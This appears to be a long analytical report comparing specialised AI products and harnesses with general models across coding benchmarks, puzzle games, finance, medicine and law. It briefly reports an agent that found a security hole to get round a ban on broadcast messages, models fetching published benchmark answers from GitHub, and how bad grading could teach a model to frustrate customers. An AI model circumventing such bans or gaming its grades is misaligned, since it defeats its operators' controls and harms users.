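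ProgramBench gave nearly the opposite result. The agent has to write a whole program from scratch, copying an existing one that it can run but whose code it can't see. OpenCode didn't consistently help the weaker models, but it did help the strongest two: Qwen3.7-Max went from 42.9 with mini-SWE-agent to 51.7, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.1 to 52.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, did slightly better. The gains ranged from 7.3 to 9.5 points.

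Hu and colleagues then added their components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time, on the same benchmark:

| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Subagents designed for this task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Planning and skills helped a little. Subagents with general job titles, such as architecture designer or test writer, made results worse. The useful subagents had narrower jobs, such as exploring how the original program behaves, comparing the original's output with the copy's, and checking the work before submission.

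When the agent had to copy jq, a tool for processing data files, it ran the original 133 times with the simple harness and passed 25% of the tests. With the full set of components, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On a calendar program, the model was overconfident with the simple harness. It started writing after three trial runs, and its copy passed 62% of the tests. The full set of components led it to do 45 trial runs, and its copy passed 75%. The subagents contained good advice on how to copy a program, which is human knowledge of the sort Sutton warns about, but it still helped two strong models on a hard, unfamiliar task.

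Two choices in the set-up may have favoured the elaborate harnesses. To save money, Hu and colleagues allowed 300 steps per program instead of the benchmark's usual 1,000, which helps a harness that does more in each step. With Qwen3.7-Max, mini-SWE-agent made one tool call per step, while the full set of components made nearly two. The researchers also turned off every model's reasoning mode, and planning aids are more useful to a model that can't reason before it answers.

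### Reruns as a yardstick

Agents don't give the same result every time, so if a researcher runs each harness once, a lucky run looks like a better harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, dealt with this by rerunning the same model and harness and counting how many tasks switched between pass and fail.

The tests covered seven models, from small Qwen models to Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching to another harness also changed 13%, while switching to another model changed 26%.

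No harness was best for every model. On a larger set of 447 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models. Yet Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, had no clear advantage with Claude Opus 5.5. It solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 37 and OpenCode 38.

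There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode finished 8 to 9 points behind the other two on the larger set. One probable cause is that Claude Code tells the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit, while OpenCode doesn't. The limit cut off 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and all but one failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks in two runs, but by less than two points on the larger set.

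Cost differed more clearly. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in solved tasks from the more expensive harness. With Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only about 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. A short prompt doesn't guarantee a low cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent sent the least text per step but used the most tokens, because the model took 141 steps there and 104 in Claude Code.

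A test like this could easily miss a harness that reliably added three points. Liu and Han calculate that researchers would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time with 45 tasks, and a 5-point difference four times in five with 445 tasks. A small sample also weakens the Qwen result on SWE-bench Pro, where Hu and colleagues saw a gap narrow from 6 points to 2.7 on only 300 tasks.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive versions of Qwen Code, a coding harness that Alibaba was updating about ten times a week. They ran each version twice with the same Qwen model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 3,500 runs in total. The average success rate was 30.5%, with no significant upward trend. One of the earliest versions had the highest rate, 39%.

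Token use rose from an average of about 391,000 tokens a task in the first nine versions to about 668,000 in the latest. The opening prompt had grown by 8%, and the newer versions took 18% more turns. Between two releases a day apart, token use jumped by 52% while the success rate stayed at 26%. The changes had passed all the project's automated checks, because none measured how well the agent worked or how many tokens it used.

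With 50 tasks, this experiment couldn't have detected an improvement of a few points. The developers may also have designed later versions with newer models in mind. Still, months of work on the harness produced no visible improvement on a fixed model and made it much more expensive to run.

### Same model, different failures

Some differences between harnesses are too large to be luck. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a corrected version of CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce a scientific paper's result from its code and data. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the 39 tasks in Codex CLI, the coding harness from the model's maker, OpenAI, and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, an open-source harness, at the same reasoning setting.

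Part of the reason for the gap is visible in the logs. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 tried to read answers off pictures of charts in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI, where it usually worked from the program's text output. When a model read a chart because it couldn't get the original code to work properly, it was right only about half the time. Across all the harnesses, agents that found and fixed the specific fault in a paper's code succeeded 95% of the time, while those that gave up and rewrote the code, which was more common in CORE-Agent, succeeded 68% of the time.

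Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task with the CORE-Agent harness but only 82.1% with OpenCode. A harness that works for one model can make another perform much worse, so a company that sells a wrapper has to test the whole product again when it changes models.

Two harnesses with equal scores can also solve different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the tasks in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but on 12 of the 39 tasks (31%) it succeeded in one and failed in the other. That is more than twice the share of results that changed on a rerun in Liu and Han's experiment, although the experiments used different tasks and 39 is a small sample. Nadgir and colleagues calculate that choosing the best harness for each task would give 100%. Some of that gain comes from having several attempts at each task, and in practice someone would have to know beforehand which harness to choose.

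*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) provides the clearest case for specialised control code. It concerns ARC-AGI-3, a collection of visual puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. The score, out of 100, depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few moves it needs compared with people.

Rodionov compared an agent designed for ARC-AGI-3 with a general agent that used the same code and prompts for the ARC-AGI-3 games, for mazes and for ordinary command-line work. The specialised agent's harness sorted the records by level and attempt, restarted the game after a defeat, and required the model to keep a written account of how the game seemed to work. The general agent had the tools to do all of this itself. The specialised agent received no extra rules or solutions.

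| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | Specialised agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.86 | 53.19 | 18.33 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.36 | 71.11 | 18.75 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 77.33 | 92.24 | 14.91 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 90.96 | 97.85 | 6.89 |

The specialised agent's lead over the general agent shrank from about 18 points with the weakest set-up to 7 with the strongest, as Sutton's lesson would suggest. But a lead has to shrink as scores approach 100. The specialised agent made up 28% of the points that the general agent missed with the weakest set-up, and 76% with the strongest. It would therefore seem increasingly pointless to a customer who can accept nine missing points in a hundred, but still useful to one who can't.

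Another experiment tested one piece of the harness, the decision to restart the game. The instructions already told the general agent to restart after losing and not otherwise. Rodionov moved that decision from the model to a short script, which recovered between 34% and 60% of the gap, depending on the model and effort. The model had the information but didn't always use it well. The seller of the contract reviewer has a similar choice. It can write the twelve-month liability rule into the prompt and hope the model applies it, or add code that compares the number in the contract with the number in the rule.

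By Rodionov's measure of tokens weighted by price, the specialised agent also cost 4.5 times as much as the general agent with the weakest set-up and about 1.5 times as much with the strongest. He can't say how much of the gain came from better procedures and how much from additional computation. If most of it came from computation, a model maker could supply that computation without knowing anything about the games.

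He also found that one general instruction helped. He told the agent to stop and report if it became unsure, and had a script reply that it should carry on. The average ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points. Results also improved in most of the maze tests but changed little on command-line work. A technique this general is easy to copy, so it would give a wrapper only a brief advantage over a model maker's own agent.

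### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers using "simple" to mean different things. Brilliantov and colleagues built their simple agent on OpenCode, while Hu and colleagues used OpenCode as their example of a complex harness and compared it with a shell. Both can be right if good file tools are worth having but a search procedure on top of them isn't.

Reasoning mode may explain more. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning for a small Qwen model, its score in mini-SWE-agent fell by 11 points, while its scores in Claude Code and OpenCode rose by 2 to 3. One model on 45 tasks is weak evidence, but it suggests that the gap Hu and colleagues measured on ProgramBench would have been smaller with reasoning turned on.

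Models probably also need less help from a harness on familiar tasks. Model makers have had years to train on bug repair, and Hu and colleagues suspect that this is why models now need little help with it. ProgramBench and ARC-AGI-3 are newer and test less familiar kinds of work. On bug repair, the mid-strength DeepSeek models gained most from OpenCode, while on whole programs the strongest gained most. A harness seems to help most when a model is good enough to follow the procedure but not yet good enough to manage without it. As models improve, harnesses help most on harder tasks.

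For a seller, the value of the wrapper's better performance, S, is then roughly the number of failures the harness prevents multiplied by what each failure costs the customer. In the OpenHands example, the harness prevented about 14 failures per 100 tasks with the older model and five or six with the newer one. S would stay the same only if each failure cost the customer about two and a half times as much. That can happen if the customer starts trusting the product with more serious work, but the seller then has to write new control code for that work.

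### Shackles

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people at 12 organisations who build software engineering agents, and a survey of 80 more. One interviewee brought up *The Bitter Lesson*. Their team had depended on hand-written fallbacks while its model was weak, but when the model improved, the fallbacks became "shackles that constrained its performance".

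This could happen to the contract reviewer. Suppose an early model couldn't handle forty pages at once, so the engineers split each contract into ten parts and had the model review them separately. A later model can read the whole contract, but the code still gives it four pages at a time. It approves clause 14 because clause 31, which overrides it, is in a different part. A general agent using the same model reads both clauses together. The seller's S would then be negative because of code that once improved the product.

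Lyu and colleagues advise teams to separate the lasting parts of a harness from those that only compensate for a model's current weaknesses. In their survey, 67.9% of respondents rated this practice effective, a lower share than for most other practices. One interviewee predicted that context management, compression and fast checking would outlast the next model, while shallow additions would not. The ProgramBench results fit poorly with the prediction about compression, which lowered scores by 4 to 5 points. But compression also cut the tokens sent to the models by 54% and 77%, so sellers may keep it to save money even when it makes the product slightly worse.

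A team may not be able to tell which parts have become useless. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether an agent's output was good. One described running the same model and harness twice, getting different scores, and not knowing whether chance or the design was the cause. When model makers update their models, a product's behaviour can also change even though its own team has changed nothing. By Liu and Han's calculation, a seller with 50 test contracts would often miss even a drop of 13 points, so an old workaround could go on doing harm for a long time.

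Some control code limits what a model can do, and better models don't make it obsolete. An interviewee described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a security hole, and got around a ban on sending broadcast messages. A less capable agent might have given up. Lyu and colleagues recommend enforcing such limits outside the prompt, for example by intercepting the model's tool requests, giving it as few permissions as possible, and requiring a person's approval for risky actions. In the survey, 80.8% of respondents rated this as effective.

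### What benchmarks miss about products

None of these experiments compared a vertical product with a general agent on customers' own work. Rodionov's test on puzzle games comes closest, because one agent had control code for a particular kind of task. The others mostly compare general coding harnesses, on tasks that are tidier than customers' work.

A harness can also score well on a benchmark by making it easy for the model to look up published answers. In early runs with internet access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published repair from GitHub in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and cut off network access.

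Another problem is that narrow tests can miss faults in the complete system. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) contains 53 tasks from SGLang, software that companies use to run AI models for many users at once. For 19 of the tasks, it also tests the complete system by starting the server and sending it requests. Agents' work on these 19 tasks passed all the other tests 69.4% of the time, but the pass rate fell to 45.9% when the complete-system tests were included. In one task, 16 of 33 attempts looked correct but failed to serve the model properly. A harness that checked the complete system would get no credit for catching such faults on a benchmark without these tests.

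Professional work outside software leaves much more room for improvement. Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *PLE*, collected 85 assignments in electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering. In one, the agent has to check a cost estimate against drainage drawings and write a memo for an engineer's signature. The researchers tested 14 models in seven publicly available harnesses. The best combination, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, averaged 50.6% and cost $17.18 a task. They note that pass-or-fail checks can miss the quality a client pays for. For example, two wiring plans may both meet the building code although one costs over 20% more to install. A specialist seller could do well here, but it would have to beat Claude Code.

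Customers also work alongside these tools. Nadgir and colleagues had five researchers reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. Working without one took about 2.1 times as long. In 19 of 25 sessions with the agent, it finished without help after the initial set-up. In the other six, the researcher had to intervene, usually with a small suggestion but once to correct major errors. A product's value depends a good deal on how quickly a person notices that an agent has gone wrong and how easily they can correct it, and a benchmark that runs the agent alone doesn't measure either.

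## Built-in expertise and models trained for one field

Unlike the control code, the contract reviewer's checklist contains legal knowledge, such as which clauses in a supply contract tend to cause trouble. A model trained on enough contracts and commentaries could learn the same things, so Sutton's lesson seems to apply to this part of the product too.

Sellers have built expertise into their products by training a model on one field's texts and by giving a general model expert instructions and licensed sources. More recently, some have let a model learn from how customers use the product.

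### A model for finance

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced its own language model, a 50-billion-parameter model trained from scratch using a collection of 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) explain in *BloombergGPT* that Bloomberg's analysts had collected financial documents for forty years. They also thought earlier specialised models had shown that general models "cannot replace them". Bloomberg's model is a good test of how long an advantage from a field's own texts lasts, although it was never a wrapper.

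About 82% of the financial text came from web pages, so the collection was less exclusive than it sounds. Bloomberg's own articles and analyses made up 5 billion tokens, less than 1% of all the training data.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. A few months later, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared it with BloombergGPT in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, taking BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper. Most of the team worked at J.P. Morgan. The table shows both models' scores out of 100, alongside those of BLOOM, an older general model with 176 billion parameters, and of small models each trained for a single task.

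| Task | BLOOM | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news is positive or negative | 50 | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging opinions about particular companies | 53.1 | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about commodity prices | 76.5 | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 55.6 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Answering a series of questions that need calculation | 36.3 | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

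BloombergGPT did better than BLOOM on every task, although BLOOM was more than three times its size, so the financial text helped. But GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, and by 33 points on the one that needed the most reasoning. Li and colleagues suspect GPT-4's larger size explains much of its lead. OpenAI hasn't published that size, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from scale and how much from better training.

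The small models held up better than the big specialised one. They comfortably beat GPT-4 on headlines and names because those tasks are narrow and researchers had labelled examples to train on. But their performance was sensitive to the text they were trained on. One method scored 82.7 at finding names after training on similar agreements, but only 17.2 after training on general text.

### Doctors' reasoning and a model's own

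Google built Med-PaLM 2 by training a general model further on medical questions. Its prompts included worked examples by clinicians, and some answers took 44 calls to the model. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples in its prompt.

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, closed this gap without any further training of GPT-4. Their method, Medprompt, works like this:

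1. GPT-4 answers a large set of practice questions and writes out its reasoning. The program compares each answer with the correct one and throws away the reasoning that led to a wrong answer.
2. When an exam question arrives, the program converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the five practice questions with the closest numbers.
3. It puts those five questions in the prompt, together with GPT-4's own reasoning about them.
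4. It asks GPT-4 the exam question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer.

GPT-4 then scored 90.2%, with 27% fewer wrong answers than Med-PaLM 2. Step-by-step reasoning raised the score by 3.4 points, while choosing similar examples and shuffling the options raised it by 2.2 points each. These gains depend on the order in which the researchers added the techniques.

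Nori and colleagues gave GPT-4 the worked examples that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2, and it scored 83.8%. It scored 86.9% with examples it had written itself. GPT-4's explanations were longer and broke the reasoning into smaller steps, and they may also have suited its strengths and weaknesses better than the clinicians' did.

Medprompt also worked outside medicine. It raised GPT-4's scores by an average of 7.3 points on eight other exam datasets, in fields such as accounting, law and nursing, compared with 7.1 points on the medical ones. Nori and colleagues therefore describe it as a general method that makes no use of medical expertise. That is slightly too strong. Medprompt replaced the clinicians' explanations, but it still needs practice questions with answers, and someone who knew medicine had to decide which answers were correct.

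The researchers worked at Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, and they warn that exam results don't show that a model is useful in a clinic. But if the result carries over to contracts, the lawyers behind the contract reviewer would do better to mark reviews as right or wrong than to write down how they think.

### Strategies for a programming contest

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes what happened when OpenAI built its own expertise into a model for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. Entrants had ten hours to solve six problems, each divided into subtasks, and could submit up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 that had extra reinforcement learning on programming problems and used a strategy its engineers had designed for the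 contest.

For each subtask, the model wrote test inputs and 10,000 programs. The system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on those inputs, then ranked the groups with a formula that combined a learned estimate of quality with penalties for failed tests. The engineers had tuned these penalties on past contests. The system then submitted the best programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

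| System | Rating on Codeforces, a contest website | IOI 2024 score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi without the strategy | 1807 | 156 (50 programs picked at random) |
| o1-ioi with the strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

A gold medal needed about 360 points. The strategy added 57 points to o1-ioi's score but still left it in the middle of the field. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362 without any strategy. The model could already write programs good enough for a gold medal but couldn't pick them out from the rest.

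The next model, o3, was trained with much more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's staff gave it each problem, collected about 1,000 programs and submitted the 50 that had taken the model the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, often by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its output with that of its fast one. This check was part of what the engineers had designed by hand for o1-ioi. OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, using a version with more recent training data, but that data still ended before the contest.

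This looks like a small example of the Bitter Lesson, but similar strategies still achieve medal-level scores. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that took gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to a gold-medal score on the 2025 contest. The system generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits programs from each group in turn. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a pipeline that combines extra training on programming problems with a procedure that repeatedly generates and corrects solutions.

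So the hand-made strategy became outdated for OpenAI's strongest model but remained valuable for weaker ones. Unlike the hand-written features of old chess programs, it also improves as the computer generates more candidates. Sutton would probably count much of it as search.

### Legal products against ChatGPT

Most professional products are wrappers that add expert instructions, such as the checklist, and often licensed sources, such as a database of court decisions. A better model may learn everything in the instructions, but it can't read a database that the owner keeps closed. Whether a product's lead lasts therefore depends partly on which addition produces it.

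By 2023, legal publishers were promising to deal with hallucinations, the false statements and invented citations that language models produce. LexisNexis advertised citations free of them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) and found that LexisNexis's tool and two from Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 hallucinated more often, so the products were better than a general chatbot but fell far short of what was advertised.

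That comparison is out of date because general assistants can now search the web. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published a newer one, *VLAIR*, in October 2025. It compared three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with lawyers who had no generative AI. Large law firms helped to write 200 questions on US law, with reference answers. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing who had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

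ChatGPT averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as the average of the three legal products, which ranged from 78% to 81%. The legal products scored six points higher on sources, a lead worth 2.4 points of the total score. All four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

The legal products' lead came from their databases, which ChatGPT lacks. Vals AI concludes that a database can set a product apart even if it consists mainly of public documents. Expert-written procedures, however, had no visible effect on accuracy, and ChatGPT was more accurate than the legal products' average on five of the question types. ChatGPT also gave better sources for questions about very recent law, because it searches the open web, while many legal products search only their own databases.

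A cleaner experiment would give ChatGPT the same legal database. That was possible in principle, since Midpage offers a connection to ChatGPT, but Vals AI tested Midpage only as a separate product. The test may also have missed some of the products' strengths, because each question was a single prompt with no follow-up, the testers used none of the products' special workflows, and the prompt named the jurisdiction to search.

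Vendors could withdraw before the results were published, and at least one participant was a Vals AI customer. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis chose not to take part, and a third large provider, vLex, withdrew. The benchmark therefore tested whether legal databases matter without the companies that have the largest ones.

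Drafting contracts depends less on looking things up, so it is a better test of how much a product's instructions help. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports on a LegalBenchmarks.ai test in which lawyers and 13 AI tools each worked on 30 drafting tasks. The best tool was a general model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It produced a reliable first draft 73.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the best lawyer, a difference of one task.

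The legal tools had a different advantage, which was that they warned about legal risks more often. According to Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025), in tasks where a clause might be unenforceable or break a rule, they gave an explicit warning in 83% of drafts, compared with 55% for general tools and none for the lawyers. These warnings don't require a secret database and probably come from instructions to look for risks. Such instructions save lawyers from having to remember to ask, but a customer could paste a similar request into a general assistant.

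Some sellers have published more flattering results. GC AI's *In-House Legal Bench*, which uses answer keys written by attorneys, puts the company's own assistant ahead of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in every category of legal work. In LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026*, an AI judge compares each pair of reviews twice, with the order reversed the second time, and is not told which product wrote which review. These precautions are sensible, but each company chose the tasks and rivals for its own test and would have had little reason to publish a test it lost.

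Access to licensed sources is also becoming easier to buy separately. In May 2026 Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, which includes connectors to the Thomson Reuters services Westlaw and Practical Law (Activant Capital, *Legal AI*, 2026). The owner of such a database controls any advantage that comes from it, so a start-up that only licenses the database can lose that advantage when the owner also gives a general agent access.

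### Two opposite results in medicine

OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, and the company estimates that about 40% of physicians use it. UpToDate, a long-established reference work for clinicians, now has an AI product too. In June 2026, two groups tested such products against the strongest general models and came to opposite conclusions.

Researchers at the New York hospital system NYU Langone published the first result in *Nature Medicine*. Dennstädt reports the scores in *Medicine*. On 500 MedQA questions, the general models scored from 90.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 97.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), while OpenEvidence scored 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The gap was wider on 500 tasks from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, where GPT-5.2 scored 88.0 out of 100 and OpenEvidence 62.6. Twelve physicians also rated answers to 100 questions that doctors had asked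 in their daily work, and preferred those from the general models.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system had written them. They measured each system's win difference, the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost, averaged over its rivals. A system that physicians always preferred would score 100, and one that won as often as it lost would score zero. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 scored −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

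| | NYU Langone | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' questions | 100, from the hospital's own GPT assistant | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians, who scored each answer separately from 1 to 4 | 149 physicians, who compared two answers at a time |
| Result on those questions | General models 3.52 to 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24, UpToDate 3.17 | OpenEvidence first on all five criteria |
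| Possible conflict of interest | OpenEvidence says the researchers had wanted its software for a rival product | OpenEvidence helped plan the study, collected the data and paid the physicians |

In each study, the questions came from the same kind of system that won. Doctors who have both a general assistant and OpenEvidence may well send them different questions, and each seller has presumably improved its product on the questions it receives. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also won on the 187 HealthBench questions that Feng and colleagues included, though by a smaller margin (14.1 on accuracy).

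The grading may account for more of the difference. At NYU, a panel of AI models marked the HealthBench answers. Feng and colleagues had physicians choose between two answers, and argue that fixed marking schemes assume too much about what makes an answer good. When AI models repeated the physicians' comparisons, they usually agreed with the physicians about the best system but got the order of the others wrong and exaggerated the differences. GPT-5.5 especially favored its own answers. This is a reason to be careful with LegalOn's margins, too.

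Both studies have drawn objections. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute over the NYU study. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, arguing that general models may have seen the exam answers in training. It also said the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest, because it had refused their request to use its software to build an in-house medical AI. The senior researcher, Eric Oermann, stood by the results and said the team had followed the disclosure rules. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that others couldn't reproduce the test.

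The study by Feng and colleagues has a different weakness. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, but only 149 completed the survey, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. Account holders favoured OpenEvidence more strongly, but the others preferred it too, with a win difference of 22.6 on accuracy. None of the researchers worked for the company. They fixed the statistical plan in advance and published the questions, answers and ratings, which is unusually open for a study paid for by the seller.

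Smaller tests have given mixed results. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, physicians at several centres rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking above both OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, which is certified in Europe as a medical device. *Battle of the Bots* compared 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections, and the top two were OpenEvidence and Microsoft's general assistant, Copilot.

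As in law, sources explain part of the specialised product's success. OpenEvidence's largest lead in the main analysis, 38.8, was on source quality, and it grew to 59.3 when physicians could see the citations as well as the text. But OpenEvidence also led on accuracy when the citations were hidden, and the general models had web search, so something besides the reference list helped, perhaps how it selects evidence or tailors answers to doctors.

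Feng and colleagues gave the general models each question with little extra instruction. They say the comparison reflects what a clinician would encounter in ordinary use, so it does not show how well the same models would do with a carefully written medical prompt. OpenEvidence's lead may encourage both companies that sell such prompts and hospitals that plan to write their own.

Elaborate clinical procedures around a model can also add little accuracy for the extra computation they use. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which clinical agents were only modestly more accurate than plain models but, in some settings, used more than ten times as many tokens.

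Adam Rodman, a physician who runs AI programmes at a research centre and took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he looks up simple facts, such as a drug dose, in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model. For him, the specialised product's extra value, S, is positive for looking things up and negative for reasoning. A single figure for S can therefore mislead a seller whose customers do both.

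### Products that learn from use

Lawyers who use the contract reviewer accept some of its comments and delete others. Each deletion records a lawyer's judgment about contracts without anyone having to write it into a checklist. A growing number of wrapper companies train models on records like these.

The method depends on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Training an existing model further, rather than creating a new one, is called post-training. For the contract reviewer, the cycle would run as follows:

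1. The seller picks a strong open-weight model and runs the product on it.
2. The product records each job: the text the model received, the tools it used, the comments it wrote and what the lawyer did with them. Engineers call such a record a trace.
3. The seller turns outcomes into grades. An accepted comment might score 1 and a deleted one 0. Experts or another model can grade cases where the lawyer's behaviour is hard to interpret.
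4. Engineers post-train the model, either by having it imitate the good traces or by reinforcement learning, which also uses the bad ones.
5. They test the new version on jobs they had kept out of the training, release it to some customers and compare the results with the old version's.
6. The new version produces new traces, and the cycle starts again.

In its simplest form, the reinforcement learning in step 4 changes the model's parameters θ by

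Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log p(y | x)

Here x is what the model received, y is the comment it wrote, and p(y | x) is the probability the model gave to that comment. The gradient ∇ log p is the change in the parameters that would make the comment more likely, r is the grade, b is the average grade, and α sets the size of the step. The formula has no terms for legal concepts such as liability caps or indemnities. If lawyers accept 70% of comments, b is 0.7. An accepted comment then gets a weight of +0.3, which makes similar comments a little more likely, and a deleted comment gets −0.7, which makes comments like it much less likely.

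However, a poorly chosen grade can reward the wrong behavior. A customer-service company might count a conversation as resolved if the customer doesn't write back. Customers who give up in frustration don't write back either, so the model could learn to frustrate people until they give up. Similarly, a model graded on whether lawyers accept its comments could learn to write harmless but useless ones, which busy lawyers may accept because deleting them takes a click. Someone who knows the field has to notice such problems and redesign the grade, so the process still depends on expertise even though no one codes it as rules.

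Companies with many users and quick, visible outcomes have gone furthest in training their own models. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built Composer 2 on an open-weight model, and Cursor's further training accounted for about three-quarters of the total computation. Cursor reported that Composer 2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on coding benchmarks, at a lower price. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, has reported that its Apex model resolves more conversations than general models and invents far fewer facts. Its competitor Decagon says that 80% of its traffic goes through its own specialised models, which detect problems, direct the conversation, write the replies and evaluate the results.

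These are the companies' own figures, and each has something to sell. A blind test by outsiders on real customers' conversations or code would be needed to show how much of the improvement comes from the usage data and how much from a good open-weight model and a well-made harness.

This method suits law less well, since a bad clause may cause no trouble for years and clients guard their documents closely. Of two rivals in legal AI, Harvey fine-tuned its own models, whereas the Swedish company Legora built its product on the model makers' strongest models, as Asplund explains in *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world*. The research firm Sacra estimates that Legora reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue in April 2026, about a third of Harvey's figure. Harvey's own models didn't keep Legora out of the market, and some law firms now pay for both products and move lawyers between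 them.

### Whether the next model erases the gain

Tests of open-weight medical models give the best independent evidence about post-training, although the models' developers mostly trained them on published medical data, not usage records. These models usually beat the general models they started from. *Medmarks* (2026) finds gains over the starting models on most of its datasets. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), medical training improved two small models by about 17% and 20% relative to the originals.

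Yet Qwen3-8B, a small general model with no medical training, had the best average score in that second comparison. The even smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking beat several larger medical models. Both belonged to a newer generation of general models, whose better reasoning helped more than the specialists' extra medical training. Newer general models had also overtaken BloombergGPT and o1-ioi. Additional training on programming had raised o1-ioi's Codeforces rating by 134 points, but o3 later scored about 900 points higher than o1-ioi.

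*LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on medical cases. The general model GPT-5.2 led with 39.2%, well above the best medical model. Medical training did let MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, come close to Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both scored very low, at 5.9% and 6.4% respectively.

A seller that learns from use can discard its old model, keep the traces and grades, and post-train the next open-weight model on them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open-weight model resolves 60% of a company's support requests, post-training raises this to 70%, and the best rented model resolves 66%. A new rented model then reaches 75%, which puts the seller behind. Some months later, a new open-weight model resolves 70% without post-training. Post-training it on the same traces adds only seven points, because it already handles some of the cases the old model had to learn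 from them, but the resulting 77% puts the seller ahead again.

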